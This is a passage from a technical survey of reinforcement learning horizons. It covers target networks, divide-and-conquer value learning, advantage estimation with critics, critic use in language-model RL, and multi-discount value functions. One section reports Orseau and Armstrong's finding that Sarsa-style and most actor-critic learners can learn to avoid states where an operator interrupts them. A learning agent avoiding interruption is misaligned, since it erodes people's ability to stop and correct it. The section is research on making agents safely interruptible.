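A single step has a known value of γ. Combining two single-step values gives the value of a two-step route, combining two of those gives the value of a four-step route, and 12 doublings reach 4,096 steps. One-step TD needs a chain of 4,095 bootstraps to cover the same distance. In practice, Transitive RL picks the split point w at random from the states on a logged route, with a loss that favours higher-valued splits. Jeon and Lee proved that the longest chain of bootstraps then grows with the logarithm of the horizon on average, but in proportion to the horizon in the worst case. Their method, DCRL, always splits at the midpoint, which makes the growth logarithmic in every case. It also trains short segments before the longer ones that depend on them.

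The logarithm gives the number of levels, but each level can contain many estimates. Suppose the learner already knows the value of every 64-step segment of a 4,096-step route. An n-step method with n = 64 reaches the start through 63 bootstraps in a row. A tree of midpoints has only 6 levels, but it still takes 63 joins to combine the 64 segments. In terms of distance, the errors of two joined segments add up, and each join adds another residual. The final error is therefore a sum of 63 residuals in both cases. A shallow tree carries value to the start in fewer rounds of updates, but the error is smaller only if the residuals are smaller.

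The experiments suggest that the order of training keeps these errors small. As combination locks grew from 256 to 2,048 states, DCRL's error stayed nearly flat, while the errors of n-step TD and Transitive RL rose quickly, even though Transitive RL's chains are also short on average. On the humanoid maze, DCRL succeeded 93% of the time. Splitting at random points instead of midpoints made the trees deeper, but the success rate was still 92%. Training the longest segments first reduced the success rate to 18%, which is consistent with long segments learning from estimates that were still wrong.

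Transitive RL reached 97% and 51% on the two button puzzles, about the same as n-step TD, but without choosing n for each task. DCRL reached 100% and 87%. With the eight cubes, Transitive RL scored 0% and DCRL 5%, both below SHARSA's 15%.

Both methods assume that transitions are deterministic. If an attempted step from s to g works only half the time, the logged successes still give V(s, g) a value of γ, as if the step always worked. *GTRL* (2026), which adds temporal-difference learning to the divide-and-conquer update, notes that V(s, g) can be no higher than γ, since reaching another state takes at least one step. Park and colleagues leave open whether divide and conquer can give unbiased values when transitions are random, or work for rewards other than reaching a goal.

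## Target networks and the delay they add

One-step estimates can diverge, as they did in Abraham and colleagues' humanoid maze. This can happen when raising an estimate also raises its target. The estimate then never reaches its target, and more training moves it further from the true value.

### Two states and one parameter

The smallest standard example has two states and a single parameter w. The estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The first state leads to the second and every reward is 0, so the true values are 0, which the learner could represent exactly with w = 0. If the learner updates only the first state, the target is γ × 2w and the update is

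w ← w + α(2γ − 1)w

With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and w = 10, the first state has an estimate of 10 and a target of 19.8. The update raises w to 10.98, which also raises the second state's estimate from 20 to 21.96, so the TD error grows from 9.8 to 10.76. Every update multiplies w by 1.098, and after 100 updates w is about 115,000. A smaller α slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w diverges for any γ above one half.

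This divergence requires bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data together, a combination researchers call the "deadly triad". Without bootstrapping, the target would be the observed return of 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. With a table instead of a shared parameter, the first state's estimate would move towards the second's, which would stay fixed.

The data are off-policy because the learner never updates the second state. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (Che, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) completes the example with a loop from the second state back to itself. Updating the second state lowers w, since the target γ × 2w is slightly below 2w. A learner that followed the policy would spend nearly all its time in the loop. At γ = 0.99, w shrinks on average if more than about 96% of the updates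 are to the second state, and grows if fewer are.

On-policy data guarantee convergence only for linear approximation. With nonlinear approximators, such as neural networks, TD can diverge even on-policy.

### A delayed copy

The 2015 version of DQN keeps a second network, the target network, which is a copy of the main one. With θ for the main network's parameters and θ⁻ for the copy's, the target is

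r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), with the maximum over a′

The copy stays frozen for C updates, and then the learner overwrites θ⁻ with θ. Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, traces the other common form to DDPG, a method for continuous actions. There the copy is a slow average, which moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the main network at each update:

θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻

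Between refreshes, a learner with a frozen copy solves an ordinary regression problem with fixed targets. In the two-state example with updates to the first state only, w moves towards 1.98 times the copy's value and stops there. With C = 100, w rises from 10 to 19.8 over the first 100 updates, whereas without the frozen copy it would reach 115,000. It nearly doubles with every refresh, so it still diverges, but far more slowly.

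### How long a distant reward takes to arrive

The copy also delays the spread of correct values. In the corridor example, with a table, one-step targets and every estimate starting at 0, including the copy's, only the last state has a nonzero target until the first refresh. The estimate for the state before it stays at 0 however many updates it gets, because its target depends on the copy's estimate for the last state, which is still 0. Value therefore moves back at most one step per refresh. At C = 10,000, the reward cannot affect the estimate for a state 100 steps before the last one until 100 refreshes, or a million updates, have passed.

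This assumes that the main network has time to fit its targets before each refresh. If each estimate closes only a fraction f of the gap to its target between refreshes, the coin-toss formula still applies, with f as the learning rate and refresh periods in place of episodes. With α = 0.1 and a refresh every 10 episodes, f is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The state at d = 50 reaches half its final value after 78 periods, or 780 episodes, compared with 507 episodes for a learner without a target network. With a refresh every 100 episodes, f is almost 1 and the state needs only 51 periods, but these take 5,100 episodes.

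An averaged copy has no such waiting periods. At τ = 0.005, half of a sudden change in the main network reaches the copy within about 140 updates, and the average lag is 1/τ, or 200 updates. Each step that value moves back adds another lag of this size, so 100 steps add about 20,000 updates to the time the main network needs to fit its targets.

Ten-step targets cut these delays by a factor of ten, because each refresh then carries value back ten steps.

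| Copy | Delay over 100 steps, one-step targets | Delay over 100 steps, ten-step targets |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every 10,000 updates | 1,000,000 updates | 100,000 updates |
| Refreshed every 1,000 updates | 100,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
| Averaged with τ = 0.005 | about 20,000 updates | about 2,000 updates |

Generalisation between similar states can shorten these delays further, because each refresh copies every estimate that has changed. However, values that arrive early this way may again be wrong.

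### Old estimates in new targets

With a target network, the reward in each target comes from the data, and the estimated value of everything after it comes from an earlier copy of the learner. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, treat this copy as what training optimises and the main network as a means of computing the next copy.

When a tabular learner evaluates a fixed policy, the number of refreshes acts as a horizon. If the copy starts at 0 everywhere and the learner fits its targets fully in each period, its estimates after k periods equal the expected discounted sum of the next k rewards, which is Vᵏ from fixed-horizon TD. With γ = 0.99 and C = 10,000, the estimates after 200,000 updates include only the next 20 rewards.

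Suppose the five-state corridor is fully trained at γ = 0.9, and we then freeze the copy permanently and remove the exit reward. With new data, V(5) falls to 0, but V(4) stays at 0.9 and V(1) at 0.6561, because their targets use the copy's old estimates, which still include the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that learning cannot progress if the target never changes, but it can progress by one step, because the learner still adapts to changes in the next reward. The part of each target that estimates later rewards stays fixed. Some methods use a permanently fixed value function on purpose.

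### Choosing the refresh period

Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat each refresh period in tabular Q-learning as one approximate Bellman update. Let Eₙ be the largest error in the estimates at refresh n, and ηₙ the expected error in fitting the frozen targets. Then, on average,

Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

A longer period reduces the fitting error ηₙ because the learner can average over more samples, but it allows fewer refreshes and so fewer multiplications by γ. A rough fit is good enough early in training, when Eₙ is large, but later the fitting error dominates. Weissmann and colleagues prove that growing the period by a factor of γ^(−2/3) at each refresh removes a logarithmic factor from the number of samples needed with the best constant period. At γ = 0.99, the period then doubles about every 103 refreshes.

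They also tried constant periods on a small grid and on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With short periods, the agent sometimes failed entirely. With medium periods, it could learn quickly but then levelled off, and with long periods it learned slowly but succeeded.

Target networks hurt performance on some problems. *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning with Regularized Corrections* (2020) tested refreshes every 4, 64 and 256 updates on a set of control tasks where Q-learning already worked well, and Q-learning did worse with target networks than without them.

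### When a copy restores convergence

Fellows and colleagues tested target networks on Baird's counterexample, the seven-state problem on which off-policy TD diverges. They fixed α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 and varied only the refresh period. Training diverged when the target network was refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged with periods of 500 or more.

A long period works in Baird's problem but not in the two-state example because of how well the learner can fit the frozen targets. Baird's problem has eight weights for seven states, and the learner can match any set of frozen targets exactly. A full fit is then the same as a tabular Bellman update, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the two-state example, one parameter has to fit two targets. If both states get equal numbers of updates, the best compromise multiplies w by 1.2γ, or 1.188, at each refresh, so even an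 infinitely long period would not help.

Fellows and colleagues' theorem applies the same logic to networks in general. If full fits would bring the parameters closer to the solution, a small constant learning rate and a long enough refresh period will get the learner close to it and keep it there. The theorem also requires the regression problem's curvature to be bounded away from zero, which may not hold for a large neural network. Fellows and colleagues show that adding regularisation can make full fits converge without moving the solution. If the learning rate shrinks to zero, a fixed refresh period no longer helps, because the main network barely moves between refreshes and the frozen targets are almost the same as live ones.

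Lee proves a similar result for Q-learning with linear features. If full fits converge under every possible switching between greedy policies, learning also converges with any sufficiently long period or any sufficiently small τ, given a suitable learning rate. Lee also points out that ordinary updates can converge where full fits diverge. This happens if the second state's estimate is −2w instead of 2w and the learner again updates only the first state. Without a copy, each update at α = 0.1 multiplies w by 0.702, so w goes to 0. A full fit multiplies w by −1.98. With a periodic copy at the same α, the learner converges if it refreshes the copy every 10 updates or fewer and diverges otherwise.

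Che and colleagues combine a target network with over-parameterisation, meaning more parameters than distinct data points. For linear features, they prove that the combination converges when the updates cover all states and actions, or when the data consist of complete episodes. Neither part is enough alone, since a target network with one parameter fails on the two-state example, and an over-parameterised learner without a target network diverged on Baird's counterexample.

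Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, proved that several off-policy methods converge when projections and a penalty on large weights are added, but they converge to the solution of the penalised problem rather than the original one. Che and colleagues note that such a solution can have larger errors than setting every estimate to 0.

A plain copy does not change the final estimates. Once learning has converged, the copy and the main network agree, so the estimates satisfy the same equation as they would without a copy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that target networks stabilize learning without changing what it converges to. Raising a distant reward therefore changes the final estimates by the same amount with or without a copy, as long as the refreshes continue.

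### Critics without a target network

Methods that converge without a target network have long existed. Gradient TD methods, for example, follow the gradient of a true error measure, but De Asis notes that they have a reputation for learning slowly. More recent methods keep the ordinary TD update and change the network instead.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues argue in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) that the delay in a target network wastes data. They trace off-policy instability to next states whose value estimates change more with the parameters than the estimates being trained, as 2w changes more than w. Their remedy combines LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size for each input, with a penalty on large weights. A crude equivalent in the two-state example would scale both features to 1. The TD error would then be −(1−γ)w, and w would shrink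 with every update, but the learner could no longer tell the two states apart. In a wide network, inputs can still produce different patterns of activity after rescaling. Gallici and colleagues prove that TD converges with this kind of regularisation, even off-policy, and their method also converged on Baird's counterexample.

The PQN algorithm removes the target network and also replaces DQN's large store of past transitions with many copies of the environment running in parallel. On Atari games it was competitive with Rainbow, a more elaborate descendant of DQN, and it trained up to 50 times faster than traditional DQN without needing more data. Because PQN makes both changes, this speed-up doesn't measure how much the target network alone slows training.

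*CrossQ* (2019) reported a less favourable result for LayerNorm in actor-critic learning, where it kept training stable without a target network but performed worse on average than training with one. CrossQ instead normalises each feature across a batch of examples. This is difficult because the current actions come from stored data and the next actions from the latest policy, so the two sets have different statistics. *Exploring the robustness of TractOracle methods in RL-based tractography* (2025), which applies the method to brain imaging, explains that the learner solves this by passing both sets through the same network in one batch and normalising them together. With this change, CrossQ learned faster than the baseline with a target network.

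The method can still be hard to tune. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) found it brittle on the DeepMind Control tasks, a standard benchmark for controlling simulated bodies. Also normalising the weights made it stable and allowed more updates per sample.

Removing the target network removes its delay, so value travels at the speed of the underlying one-step or n-step updates. The bootstrapped part of each target still comes from the learner's earlier training, but it is as recent as the last update. *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (2026) describes a compromise by Vincent and colleagues (2025) that keeps a separate target copy of only the output layer. The main and target networks share all the other layers, which saves memory and means that an old output layer computes the bootstrapped estimate from up-to-date features.

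## What a critic adds to the update of a single action

In actor-critic learning, the actor is a policy that picks actions, and the critic's value estimates determine how training changes that policy. Each change concerns one action in one state and often uses only one observed reward. Any information about later rewards comes from the critic.

### One action and its advantage

After taking action a in state s, the learner changes the policy's parameters θ by

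θ ← θ + α Â ∇log π(a|s)

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes a more probable in s, and Â is an estimate of the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The update makes the action more probable if Â is positive and less probable if it is negative. The rule itself has no horizon, so the extent to which the update accounts for later rewards depends entirely on how Â is estimated.

The simplest choice is the one-step TD error. If the critic is exact, the average TD error after action a is

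E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

The TD error is then an unbiased estimate of the advantage, and the advantage covers the whole discounted future.

In the corridor at d = 50 with γ = 0.99, the learner can leave for a reward of 0.3 or carry on towards an exit worth 0.605. If this is the only choice in the corridor and the policy picks each option half the time, V(s) is 0.4525. Carrying on gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 0.611, so its TD error is 0.99 × 0.611 − 0.4525, or about 0.15, and the update makes it more likely. Leaving has a TD error of 0.3 − 0.4525, or about −0.15. With a critic that is 0 everywhere, the TD errors would be 0 for carrying on and 0.3 for leaving, and training would push the policy towards leaving for the immediate reward.

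Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe this effect by splitting the advantage into the action's effect on each later reward. Carrying on lowers the expected immediate reward by 0.15 and raises the expected reward 50 steps later by 0.5. The discounted sum is −0.15 + 0.605 × 0.5, or about 0.15, the same as before. With an exact critic, the TD errors at all later steps average zero whichever action the learner took, so the first TD error contains the action's entire effect.

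Only some of a critic's errors bias the update. An error in V(s) shifts the TD errors of all actions in s equally, and because the action probabilities add up to 1, the resulting changes to the policy cancel on average. An error in V(s′) doesn't cancel if different actions lead to different states. In the example, training would favour leaving if the critic's value for the state reached by carrying on were more than about 0.31 too low. In Gözel's problem with a hidden disturbance, all six one-step actor-critic runs that started at the best strength, 1.65, moved away from it and reached about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

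### Generalized advantage estimation

To rely less on the critic, the learner can include more TD errors. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) does this by using the λ-return minus V(s) as its estimate. As in TD(λ), this equals a sum of TD errors in which each later one has a further factor of γλ:

 = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

At λ = 0 this is the one-step TD error, and at λ = 1 it is the whole observed return minus V(s).

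Writing out the TD errors shows how much of the future the learner observes and how much the critic fills in. A reward l steps after the next one has weight γˡ in the objective. The observed reward itself enters  with weight (γλ)ˡ. The remaining γˡ(1−λˡ) comes through the critic's estimates at the states in between, if they are accurate. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights are:

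| Steps after the next reward | Weight in the objective | From the observed reward | Through the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 17 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 0.36 |

The weights on observed rewards add up to 1/(1−0.9405), or about 17, while the objective's weights add up to 100. For rewards 14 or more steps ahead, more than half of the weight comes through the critic.

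If the critic were stuck at 0, the same formula would train the policy with a discount of 0.9405. Carrying on at d = 50 would then be worth 0.047, so the policy would learn to leave for 0.3. With an exact critic, λ doesn't change the average update. Schulman and colleagues also note that a γ below 1 changes the policy that training favours, however accurate the critic is, whereas a λ below 1 adds bias only when the critic is wrong.

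In Schulman and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, intermediate values of γ and λ worked best. For a two-legged walker, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. One-step estimates had too much bias to work well. The researchers trained the critic on whole observed returns and noticed no difference when they used λ-returns instead. An actor can therefore bootstrap from a critic trained without bootstrapping. Training the critic this way also avoids the slow backward spread of value.

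### Whose future the critic estimates

An action's advantage depends on what the learner does afterwards, and different critics estimate it for different later behavior. Suppose an action leads to a second choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and the current policy picks the better one a tenth of the time. Without discounting, a critic for the current policy values the action at 0.1, while Q-learning values it at 1 because it uses the value of the best second choice. If the alternative to the action is a certain reward of 0.5, updates from the first critic make the policy less likely to take the action, even though Q-learning ranks it higher, at least until the policy gets better at the second choice.

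In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) found that this difference matters for human oversight. They asked whether a learner that people repeatedly interrupt will learn to avoid interruptions. One of their examples has two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 2, while action b gives 0.9 and stays in state 1. In state 2, a gives 1 and b gives 0. An operator sometimes interrupts the learner in state 2 by forcing it to take b.

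Without interruptions, always taking a is best and has a value of 1/(1−0.5) = 2. Now suppose the operator interrupts at least half the visits to state 2. Sarsa's target for a in state 1 then often includes the value of the forced action, which lowers the value of a in state 1 to at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75. Always taking b in state 1 has a value of 0.9/(1−0.5) = 1.8. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in state 1, where nobody interrupts it, although no reward depends on avoiding interruptions.

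Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action in state 2, whichever action the operator forces. Forcing b can lower only the estimate for b in state 2, so in state 1 the value of a stays at 2, while the value of b is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning's own policy becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task in the limit, even if the probability of interruption rises towards 1. The probability must rise slowly enough that the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the proof covers tables rather than neural networks. The same guarantee holds for Sarsa if its target samples the next action from the policy it would have followed without the interruption.

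The result also depends on treating an interruption as a forced action. Orseau and Armstrong's other example is a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them inside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. If the robot's data record this as something that happens outside rather than as a forced action, Q-learning's value estimates will include it too, because Q-learning maximizes over the robot's actions, not the environment's responses.

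Most actor-critic methods resemble Sarsa here, because their critics learn from what followed under the policy that acted, including any interruptions. Correcting only the critic would not be enough when λ is above 0, since the observed rewards that GAE uses also come from interrupted episodes. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safe in this sense.

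### Language models with and without a critic

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, each token (a word or part of one) is usually an action, and the text so far is the state. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. PPO trains a critic alongside the model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic, and instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so before rescaling, every token in a correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25.

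*EAU* (2026), which itself uses PPO, describes critic-free methods as the main choice in recent work because they need fewer resources to train and give unbiased advantages. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that a separate critic roughly doubles training memory.

GRPO does not bootstrap, but its objective covers the whole episode. The first token of a 10,000-token response gets full-weight credit for the final reward. Dropping the critic would shorten the horizon only if the learner kept λ below 1 and used nothing in place of the critic's estimates, as with the critic stuck at 0. GRPO instead uses the whole observed reward.

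A critic can be used without bootstrapping. With γ = λ = 1, the TD errors add up to R − V(s), where R is the final reward. As *WEIR* (2026) points out, the critic's target is then R at every turn. Such a critic reduces the noise in the updates, but all the information about the future comes from the observed reward.

Methods for agents that take many turns, for example to search the web or run code, differ in how they use λ. SAO, from Hou and colleagues, adjusts λ to the number of tokens l. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPO, which applies λ once per turn. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also discounts between turns. The table shows how a reward at the end of a 20-turn episode enters the update of the first action. It takes γ as 1 for SAO and uses the turn-level advantage for MPO and VETTA.

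| Method | γ | λ in the policy update | Total weight | From the observed reward | Through the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| PPO with λ = 1 | 1 | 1 per token | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SAO | 1 | 1 − 1/(1.5l) per token | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| MPO | 1 | 0.80 per turn | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| VETTA | 0.95 per turn | 0.95 per turn | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

SAO's split is about the same for any length l, because (1 − 1/(1.5l))ˡ is close to e^(−1/1.5). MPO has the same objective horizon as GRPO but gets almost all of the distant reward's weight from its critic. SAO and MPO train their critics on whole returns. VETTA is the only method here with a shorter objective horizon, about 20 turns, because of its γ.

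Some methods are hybrids. *GAGPO* (2026) has no learned critic, but it still bootstraps because it builds value estimates from groups of sampled episodes and computes GAE-style advantages from them. Conversely, Chen and colleagues describe a version of PPO that copies the episode's reward to the end of every response and runs GAE within each response separately. Each response gets credit for the whole episode's outcome through the copied reward, without any value estimates passing between turns.

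### Results for agents with many turns

One practical reason to bring critics back is that GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, and agents' episodes vary greatly in length. A critic can evaluate a single episode as soon as it ends. Hou and colleagues report that SAO was part of the training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In their experiments, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with SAO solved 29.8% of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0% when trained with GRPO and the same stabilising changes. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with Python available, the model scored 97.3% with SAO and 93.5% with GRPO.

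A more direct test replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards on the same prompt, and the AIME score fell to 79.8%. However, Hou and colleagues had pretrained their critic on a large amount of data. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced a light version without that pretraining and found that it beat GRPO on multi-turn tasks but lost to it on single-turn reasoning, and lagged well behind early in training.

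In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to work in a Linux terminal for 300 or more turns. They sampled one episode per task, so the critic was the only baseline. Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. Critic-based training can therefore work on episodes of that length, but they did not run a critic-free version for comparison.

Ren and colleagues and Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of method. The table gives success rates or scores in percent. The first three rows use 4-billion-parameter models, the Sokoban row uses a 3-billion-parameter model, and the ScienceWorld row uses a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows MPO in the first three rows and VETTA in the others.

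| Task | GRPO | PPO, token-level critic | MPO or VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web search) | 39.3 | 40.9 | 48.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with search) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 9.9 |
| Automation Bench | 4.3 | 11.7 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, reward only for success | 28.7 | 35.4 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, frequent rewards | 60.9 | 29.2 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.6 | 52.2 |

An ordinary token-level critic helped on four of the six tasks and hurt on two, badly in Sokoban with frequent rewards. MPO and VETTA did better on all six, so how a method divides credit between turns seems to matter at least as much as having a critic. GiGPO, a critic-free method that compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes, also reached 63.8% on the first Sokoban task. These comparisons rest on few training runs. Ren and colleagues had one run per method and model size and picked its best checkpoint.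 The repeated tests by Chen and colleagues measure variation in sampling from a trained model, not between training runs.

The evidence is mixed on whether to estimate values per turn or per token. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, token-level values gave 89.8% on AIME after 400 steps, against 87.3% for the better of two turn-level versions. Ren and colleagues found that turn-level advantages alone slightly beat PPO on web search, scoring 41.8%, and that adding differences between tokens within each turn raised the score to 48.1%. In VETTA, those differences come entirely from the critic. With γ and λ both 1 per token, every token in a response has the same observed return, which cancels when the method subtracts the response's average.

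### When the critic misses the changes

When a policy relies on its critic to account for distant rewards, the critic's estimates need to reflect how each action changes the chance of success. To test the critic's estimates, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped a language model at intermediate points in its responses, sampled several continuations from each point, and averaged their rewards. The chance of success often changed sharply within a response, while the critic's estimates stayed nearly flat.

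Part of their explanation is that every token in a response has the same target R. The average squared error then equals the squared error of the average estimate plus the variance of the estimates, so any variation within that response raises the loss. The true values still minimise the expected loss over many responses, so a critic might learn changes in value within a response slowly or poorly, but this doesn't explain why it would never learn them. Neighbouring tokens also produce very similar updates. When Li and colleagues trained the critic on only three well-separated points per response, its error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

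Early in training, a critic may have learned nothing useful. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) reports that errors in the initial values outweighed the rewards and caused large, disruptive changes to the policy. The method therefore trains the critic alone for the first 15 steps. It discards the critic when training ends, but the policy keeps the preferences that the critic helped to produce.

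A flat critic can also make training short-sighted when γ is 1. If the critic's estimate is the same number v throughout an episode, all the TD errors are 0 except the last, which is R − v. GAE then gives an action k steps before the end an advantage of λᵏ(R − v). At λ = 0.95, an action 100 steps before the end gets 0.6% of the last action's credit. At λ = 1, both actions get the full R − v.

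## Value functions shared across discount factors

The same stream of rewards can train any number of value functions, each with its own γ. A learner that acts on a small discount factor may therefore also hold values for much larger ones. There are three places where the long-discount values could affect what its policy does:

- the *targets*, if the target for one discount contains an estimate made for another
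- the *network weights*, if outputs for different discounts share them
- the *choice of output*, if the policy acts on an output with a longer discount than its nominal one

### Targets that mix discounts

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, introduced TD(Δ), which builds a long-discount value out of shorter ones. Take a short discount γ_S and a long one γ_L, and let V_S and V_L be their value functions under the same policy. The learner trains V_S with ordinary TD. Instead of V_L it learns the difference W = V_L − V_S. The two Bellman equations are

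V_L(s) = E[r + γ_L V_L(s′)]

V_S(s) = E[r + γ_S V_S(s′)]

Subtracting the second from the first removes the reward:

W(s) = E[γ_L V_L(s′) − γ_S V_S(s′)]

Since V_L(s′) is V_S(s′) + W(s′), this becomes

W(s) = E[(γ_L − γ_S)V_S(s′) + γ_L W(s′)]

The expression in brackets is the target for W. It is an ordinary TD target with discount γ_L, except that (γ_L − γ_S)V_S(s′) replaces the reward. With more than two discounts, the learner keeps one difference for each neighbouring pair, and adding these differences to the value at the smallest discount gives the value at the largest.

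In the corridor with discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, both values of the last state are 1, so W is 0 there. One state back, W's target is 0.09 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.09, which is 0.99 − 0.9. At d = 50, V_S is 0.005 and W is 0.600, which add up to the correct 0.605. The exit reward enters W's target only through V_S, which is high near the exit, and W's own bootstrapping carries that information back to earlier states.

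Information passes only from V_S to W, because the target for W contains V_S, while the target for V_S contains only the reward and V_S itself. If V_S is stored in a table, an error of 5 in every value of W would not change it. But in a task that never ends, an error of 0.1 in every value of V_S makes W wrong by 0.1 × 0.09/0.01, or 0.9, and the long-discount value wrong by 1.

TD(Δ) is not automatically faster than ordinary TD. Romoff and colleagues proved that, with linear features, one-step targets and equal learning rates, if the pieces initially add up to the ordinary TD estimate, they still do after every update. Any gain must come from using different settings for the pieces, such as fewer observed rewards in the targets for smaller discount factors. Using fewer observed rewards reduces noise but lets errors in the values for smaller discount factors affect the values for larger ones.

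They tested the method with PPO on nine Atari games, using ten runs per game. Both versions did significantly better than the baselines in Q*bert, Ms. Pac-Man and Hero, where rewards came 12 to 13 times per 100 steps. Both did worse than the baselines in Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, where rewards came about once per 100 steps. In Zaxxon, the better version scored 3,291, compared with 7,366 for ordinary PPO. Lengthening the shortest horizon brought performance back to about the baseline's level, which is consistent with errors from the short discounts slowing the learning.

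The policy in these experiments learned from the sum of the pieces, at the longest discount, so V_S estimates what a far-sighted policy will collect in the near future. If that policy walks past the reward of 0.3 at d = 50 on its way to the exit, V_S at that state is 0.005. It would be 0.3 under a policy that took the reward and left. Long-discount training can therefore change short-discount values by changing the policy whose returns they estimate. A learner that chose its next action using the short-discount values would still take the reward and leave, because 0.3 is more than 0.005.

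### Rebuilding a long-discount value

Substituting the equation for W into itself repeatedly gives

V_L(s) = V_S(s) + (γ_L − γ_S) E[V_S(s₁) + γ_L V_S(s₂) + γ_L² V_S(s₃) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow s. The long-discount value is thus a weighted sum of short-discount values along the path. V_S(s) alone is not enough to recover it. The calculation also needs the later states, and the weights in the sum still contain γ_L.

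Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, replaced this sum with a series whose terms use only the short discount inside each sum. The zeroth-order estimate is V_S. The first-order estimate adds

(γ_L − γ_S) E[V_S(s₁) + γ_S V_S(s₂) + γ_S² V_S(s₃) + …]

Each further order applies the same operation to the term that the previous order added. This multiplies the error bound by (γ_L − γ_S)/(1 − γ_S), which is 0.9 when γ_S = 0.9 and γ_L = 0.99.

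In the corridor, the coin tosses used earlier for propagation also describe this series. The order-K estimate at distance d contains a fraction P(Binomial(d, 1 − γ_S/γ_L) ≤ K) of the true long-discount value. At d = 50, with the same two discounts, this gives:

| Order K | Estimate | Fraction of the true value, 0.605 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.031 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.60 | 99.5% |

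If γ_S is 0, V_S is the expected next reward, and the order-K estimate is the discounted sum of the next K + 1 rewards. The series is then equivalent to a truncated return without bootstrapping.

High-order terms are noisier when the learner estimates them from samples. Tang and colleagues used only the first order to estimate Q-values in robot-control tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Raising PPO's discount from 0.99 to 0.999 generally worsened its performance, while mixing in 1% of the first-order estimate generally improved it. Under the formula as written, that mixture raises the weight of a reward 100 steps away by less than 1%, so the gain may not have come from a longer horizon. Tang and colleagues also found that TD(Δ) gave no improvement without further tuning.

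A policy trained on either kind of rebuilt value has a longer objective horizon than γ_S gives. In *Delayed Geometric Discounts* (Jarboui and Akakzia, 2022), the policy maximises a weighted sum of value functions, and each function's target includes the lower-order ones. With two value functions, both at γ = 0.99, the second weights a reward t steps after the next one by (t + 1) × 0.99ᵗ. In that function, a reward 99 steps later than the next one counts about 37 times as much, although each target contains a single observed reward.

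### Network weights shared between outputs

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) gave the Atari agent Rainbow ten sets of Q-values, each with its own discount. A shared network turns the screen into a list of features, and a small separate layer for each discount turns those features into values. Each of these layers has its own targets, so they affect one another only through the shared features and the data the policy collects.

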